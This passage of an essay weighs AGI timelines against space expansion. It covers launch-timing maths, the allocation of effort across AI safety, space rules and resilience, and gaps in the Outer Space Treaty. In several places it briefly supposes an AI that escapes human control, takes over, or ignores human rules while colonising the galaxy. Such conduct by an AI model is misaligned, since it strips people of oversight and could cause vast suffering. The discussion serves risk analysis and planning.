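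An early, fast intelligence explosion could give this power to whichever company or government happened to be leading. A later date might give more people a say in the decision and more time to think about it. By Ord's figures, a century of discussion would be worthwhile if it improved what people did with the galaxies by more than one part in 50 million. But a later date alone wouldn't guarantee a better outcome, and a government strong enough to halt AI everywhere for a century would be well placed to lock in its own values.

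### Whether expansion would be good

All the arguments for reaching more galaxies assume that the beings living there would have good lives. Brian Tomasik, who gives special weight to preventing suffering, doubts that this is a safe assumption. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), he expects that an AI that escaped human control would colonise the galaxy, and he warns that it might not care about the suffering of less powerful creatures. He also asks whether its worker robots might feel pain.

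People could cause suffering on the same scale without such AI. They might run simulations of conscious minds without caring how those minds felt, or fill new planets with wild animals, many of which would starve or be eaten. If only one in a million of Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives per century were miserable, there would be 10³² miserable lives per century, about 10²¹ times the number of people who have ever lived.

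Whether this suffering outweighs the good lives depends on how many lives of each kind there are and how much weight suffering gets. If 1% of lives are miserable and the rest are equally good, anyone who counts a miserable life as more than 99 times as bad as a good life is good would conclude that expansion does more harm than good. Few utilitarians would give suffering that much weight, but some people think no amount of happiness can make up for someone else's extreme suffering.

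Bostrom replied in 2003 that a civilisation advanced enough to settle the supercluster would probably be able to make life at least minimally worth living. He seems right that it would be able to, but modern societies can afford to treat farm animals well and mostly don't. A stronger reply is that staying on Earth would not end suffering here, while a compassionate civilisation could reduce it on other worlds as well as on its own. Even if humans stayed on Earth, an AI that had escaped their control might settle the galaxy. Tomasik leaves open whether such an AI would cause more suffering than other outcomes.

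Someone who expects space expansion to do more harm than good should welcome delay, but by Ord's arithmetic a year's delay would prevent only about one part in five billion of the suffering. That benefit is as small as the loss Bostrom's utilitarian would see in the same delay. Halving the share of miserable lives would prevent half of the suffering, whenever expansion began.

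## Planning for space when the date is uncertain

A planner who prepares for only one AGI date will probably get the date wrong, and may choose the wrong preparations too. Ord's *Broad Timelines* illustrates this with Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The forecast's median was 2030, and its 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. It gave a 28% chance that such AI arrives in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the likeliest term would have a 65% chance of having the wrong plan.

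Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. Such AI would double the rate of scientific progress and could take over if it were misaligned. He warns politicians against picking whichever plausible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to shrink is no better, because it probably won't shrink until AGI is almost here. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for AGI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

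### Weighting the scenarios

A planner can compare two uses of effort by calculating the value of each. For each range of dates when AGI might arrive, the planner multiplies the probability of that range by the difference that extra work now would make if AGI arrived then. The value is the sum of these results over all the ranges. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the difference that the work would make "leverage".

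The numbers below are illustrative. The probabilities match the rough 88% chance of AGI by 2176 reached earlier. The scores are invented and show, from 0 to 10, how much a fixed extra sum spent in the next few years would improve the long-run future. General resilience means things like pandemic defences and protected food supplies, which help people survive many kinds of disaster.

| Use of effort | AGI before 2035 (40%) | 2035 to 2075 (35%) | 2075 to 2176 (13%) | Later or never (12%) | Weighted total |
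|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Rules for space | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3.8 |
| General resilience | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Self-sufficient settlement | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1.7 |

Work on AI safety is most valuable if AGI arrives soon, because few people will have had time to do it. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2075, today's safety research will probably have been about the wrong kind of system. Rules for space are most valuable if AGI arrives somewhere in between, when countries would have had time to negotiate them and get used to them. A space settlement has no value if AGI arrives before 2035, because nobody could make one self-sufficient by then.

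The median date falls between 2035 and 2075. Across the whole distribution of dates, AI safety is the first priority by a wide margin. A planner who considered only the median would put rules for space first.

Changing one score can change the ranking. If AI safety scored 4 instead of 10 for AGI before 2035, its total would drop to 3.5 and it would fall to third place. Rules for space overtake it once that score is below about 4.8. Someone might reasonably choose a score that low if they thought AI companies would ignore any further safety research before 2035. The settlement would still rank last if its highest score rose from 7 to 10, because the case in which it gets that score has only a 12% chance. It would rank first if the four probabilities were 5%, 10%, 15% and 70%, but few forecasters would accept those.

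The ranking applies to the next sum of money, not the whole budget. Suppose the scores apply when all four uses receive equal amounts, and that doubling the spending on one use halves the value of adding more. The best split is then proportional to the total scores, with about 39% for AI safety, 25% for rules, 24% for resilience and 11% for a settlement.

Forethought tried to estimate leverage if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Assuming AI doesn't take over, it judged the future to be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, when a few people would be more likely to seize power. It judged the 2035 case to be worth 55–90% more than the 2045 case, mainly because authoritarian governments might have more influence by 2045. Leaving aside how likely each date is, researchers who could cut the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035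 case should therefore favour the 2027 case only if they could cut it by about 1.5 points there.

Forethought thinks many experienced researchers meet this condition, but that donors have more leverage in the 2035 case because large sums take time to spend well. Work to improve a future in which people keep control, which would include work on rules for space, has the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away. Forethought calls its note rough, and the penalty for 2045 depends on a guess about which countries will lead AI in two decades.

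A reply on the forum page for *Broad Timelines* argues that work aimed at early AGI is usually still useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late AGI is less often useful if AGI comes early. That would favour giving more weight to early dates. However, Delaney suggests in *What timelines to act on* that people in AI companies and key government jobs should concentrate on very early dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they all share the same forecast.

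### When to launch a starship

If ships keep getting faster, a crew that leaves for another star today may arrive to find it already settled by people who left later. Every generation then has a reason to wait. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) postulates that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will reach the destination sooner. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, had already shown that with steady growth, later probes no longer overtake those that leave after a certain date.

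The interstellar travel blog Centauri Dreams quotes his example. Barnard's Star is six light years away, and a ship travelling at 150 kilometres a second, about nine times as fast as Voyager 1, would take 12,000 years to reach it. Suppose that the speed people can achieve doubles every 100 years. A crew that leaves after t years then arrives, counting from today, after

t + 12,000 × 2^(−t/100) years

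| Years before launch | Years of travel | Years from now until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 500 | 375 | 875 |
| 638 | 144 | 782 |
| 690 | 100 | 790 |
| 800 | 47 | 847 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1,012 |

The best time to leave is year 638, when the journey takes 144 years, or 1.44 (1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2) times the doubling time. Until then, waiting another year shortens the journey by more than a year, so later ships overtake earlier ones; after that, it shortens the journey by less than a year, so later ships arrive later. Centauri Dreams quotes Kennedy's round figures of a 690-year wait and a 100-year journey. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his optimum as a 635-year wait and a 145-year journey, close to the exact result.

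A slower first ship lengthens the wait but not the journey. Kennedy (2013), in *The Wait Calculation*, starts from a lower speed and gets a wait of 967 years and the same 144 years of travel. The doubling time matters far more. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, compared a steam locomotive of 1804 with Voyager 1 and found that top speeds had doubled every 15 years. At that rate, Kennedy's crew would leave in about 2163 and travel for 22 years. Heller doesn't claim that the trend will continue, and there is good reason to doubt it, since no spacecraft launched after Voyager 1 in 1977 has left the solar system faster.

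Kennedy thought it irrational to wait in the hope of a breakthrough, because a discovery big enough to justify the delay was unlikely. An intelligence explosion might be such a discovery. Suppose that every year has the same chance of a breakthrough that immediately allows ships to travel at half the speed of light, which would cut the journey to 12 years. A crew that wants to arrive as early as possible should wait as long as one more year is expected to shorten the journey by more than a year.

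| Yearly chance of a breakthrough | Years to wait before taking an ordinary ship | Length of that journey in years | Average years from now until arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 638 | 144 | 782 |
| 0.1% | 656 | 128 | 553 |
| 0.4% | 697 | 96 | 252 |
| 1% | 750 | 66 | 112 |

The middle estimate of a 48% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2176 works out at about 0.4% a year. Fast starships wouldn't follow at once, so the average wait for them would be somewhat longer than 252 years, but they would still arrive centuries before Kennedy's date on average. The launch date for an ordinary ship hardly changes, because the crew was going to wait for centuries anyway and loses nothing by taking a better ship if one appears. With a 1% yearly chance, a crew that left in year 638 regardless would have a 73% chance of being overtaken by a faster ship.

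The calculation assumes that progress happens while people wait. A commenter on Centauri Dreams objects that engineers have to build slow machines before they can build fast ones, as computer makers did. So the result is a reason to delay sending settlers to the stars, but engineers would still need to keep testing engines in the meantime.

### Which work has to come early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered which kinds of work can wait. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant problems poorly, so early work may address the wrong risk or duplicate work that others would have done anyway with better tools. He thought it plausible that specific research done decades too soon has less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

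Other work is more useful when done early. Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens, and so does training, because people use their new skills for longer. The number of supporters can grow exponentially, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting them early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some projects also have stages that must be done one after another, like the floors of a skyscraper, though he was least sure how much this mattered.

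AGI still seemed decades away when he wrote, so he advised spending the following decade mostly on building up the field. Forecasts have since moved earlier, and the time for specific research has presumably come in AI safety, though mostly not in space. Detailed designs for a city on Mars are too nearsighted to be useful now, since AGI might replace every machine in them. Deciding who may own an asteroid is better suited to early work because it is closer to choosing a direction. Among the engineering tasks, long trials of life-support systems are also worth starting early, because nobody can rush them later.

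Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds a reason to do some specific work early. Nobody knows how hard AI safety is, to within several orders of magnitude. In that situation, he argues, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success, so an extra year of work is worth less when many other people will also contribute. If AGI comes soon, the total will be small, and only people working now can add to it. He compares the value of work aimed at early AGI, S, with work aimed at late AGI, L:

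value of S / value of L = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to estimate how the two cases compare, with "soon" meaning before about 2035 and "later" meaning the five decades after that. The median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, early AGI was less than a quarter as likely as later AGI, but extra work on it was worth about three times as much.

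He then tried the opposite assumption, that work done today attracts more work in future, so a 1% boost now is still a 1% boost when people need the answer. Under this assumption, only the amount of work already done matters. The median estimate was that late AGI had received three times as much, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so work on late AGI was about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates varied so much that using a different colleague's numbers could reverse the result.

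If early and late AGI are now about equally likely, and nothing else has changed, the early case comes out ahead in both models, by 15 to 1 in one and 3 to 1 in the other. But far more people work on early AGI now than in 2015, which lowers the value of adding another.

Slow projects also lose value because AGI may arrive before they finish. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so writing one keeps about 80% of its expected value. The discount is much larger for a settlement that becomes self-sufficient only in 2110, because the probabilities in the table, with the 13% spread evenly over its period, give only about a 20% chance that AGI won't have arrived by then. The settlement would still have some value if AGI came first, but machines could probably build a better one within a few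 years.

### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

Rules for space are slow to make and hard to change. The main ones are in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than a hundred countries have joined. It leaves all countries free to explore and use space, and makes each government responsible for what its companies do there. No country may appropriate any part of space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by occupation or by any other means.

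The treaty doesn't settle who owns material that someone has dug up. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids, and Luxembourg followed in 2017. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and its partners began signing in 2020, hold that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. Critics reply that mining a deposit until nothing is left amounts to appropriating it.

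The treaty also sets no limit on how much one user may take. A company that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could say that it owned its equipment and claimed no territory, yet it would leave little sunlight for anyone else. The treaty does require countries to show "due regard" for one another's interests, but nobody has had to work out what that means on such a scale. Any country can also withdraw with a year's notice, and during an intelligence explosion, a year might be long enough for the leading country to become too strong for the others to stop.

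The Moon Agreement of 1979 was a failed attempt to fill the gaps. It declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its members to setting up a system for managing them once mining was about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty countries remain in it, and the United States, Russia and China never joined.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on some rules for space before an intelligence explosion begins. Countries could ban the ownership or use of space resources, require approval from the United Nations, or adopt a looser norm against grabbing them. They could also agree that missions beyond the solar system need broad international consent. The rules could be temporary, or take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached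 1% of the size of Earth's economy.

The choice of trigger matters. If the space economy doubled every year, it would grow from 1% to 100% of the size of the Earth's present economy in less than seven years, leaving little time to enforce a treaty against the space economy's owners. A trigger based on AI would come sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest dating the start of an intelligence explosion to when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers, and Sarma and colleagues use a similar threshold for when governments should rethink their plans. But an AI company may be the only one that knows when it has reached that threshold, so the agreement would also need to include a right to inspect AI companies.

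One reason to act early is that neither the United States nor China yet knows which of them will lead. Until they know, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of everything to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one has won, it has little reason to share. Such a deal appeals to them only if extra resources become less valuable the more a country has. A government that thought it had an 80% chance of winning would accept a guaranteed half only if half the stars were worth more than 80% as much to it as all of them. That seems likely if the government wants its citizens to be safe and rich, but unlikely if it wants to fill the universe with its own ideology.

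Early rules can also last. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the last major space agreement stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and in March 2025 they expected important new agreements by about 2027. Decisions about mining asteroids could become precedents for other stars. They also compare expansion into space to the expansion of Russia, which used better weapons to increase its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still holds most of it. A country that took the solar system's resources could dominate the others without fighting.

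MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the objection that superintelligence will make such rules for space irrelevant. The objection is that superintelligence will ignore the rules if it has its own goals and takes over, and can write better rules than today's diplomats if it serves people. They accept this reasoning for some problems, such as searching for new drugs by hand. But in space, a superintelligence that belongs to the winner can't be relied on to give the losers a share. A temporary ban on interstellar missions would also give people time to consult superintelligence before anyone had claimed the stars, and the delay would lose us a negligible number of galaxies.

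The objection holds for an AI takeover, and mostly holds for a single country so far ahead that nobody could punish it. Rules would matter much more if several powers stayed roughly equal, because a clear violation would give the others a reason to act together while they still could. If the rules turned out to be useless in half of all cases, their total in the table would fall from 3.8 to 1.9, well below general resilience but still slightly above a settlement.

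Enforcement would be hardest for ships that leave the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse think whoever holds a star system could probably defend it against later arrivals. If so, a ban would have to stop every launch, because a single probe that evaded it could secure a star system permanently.
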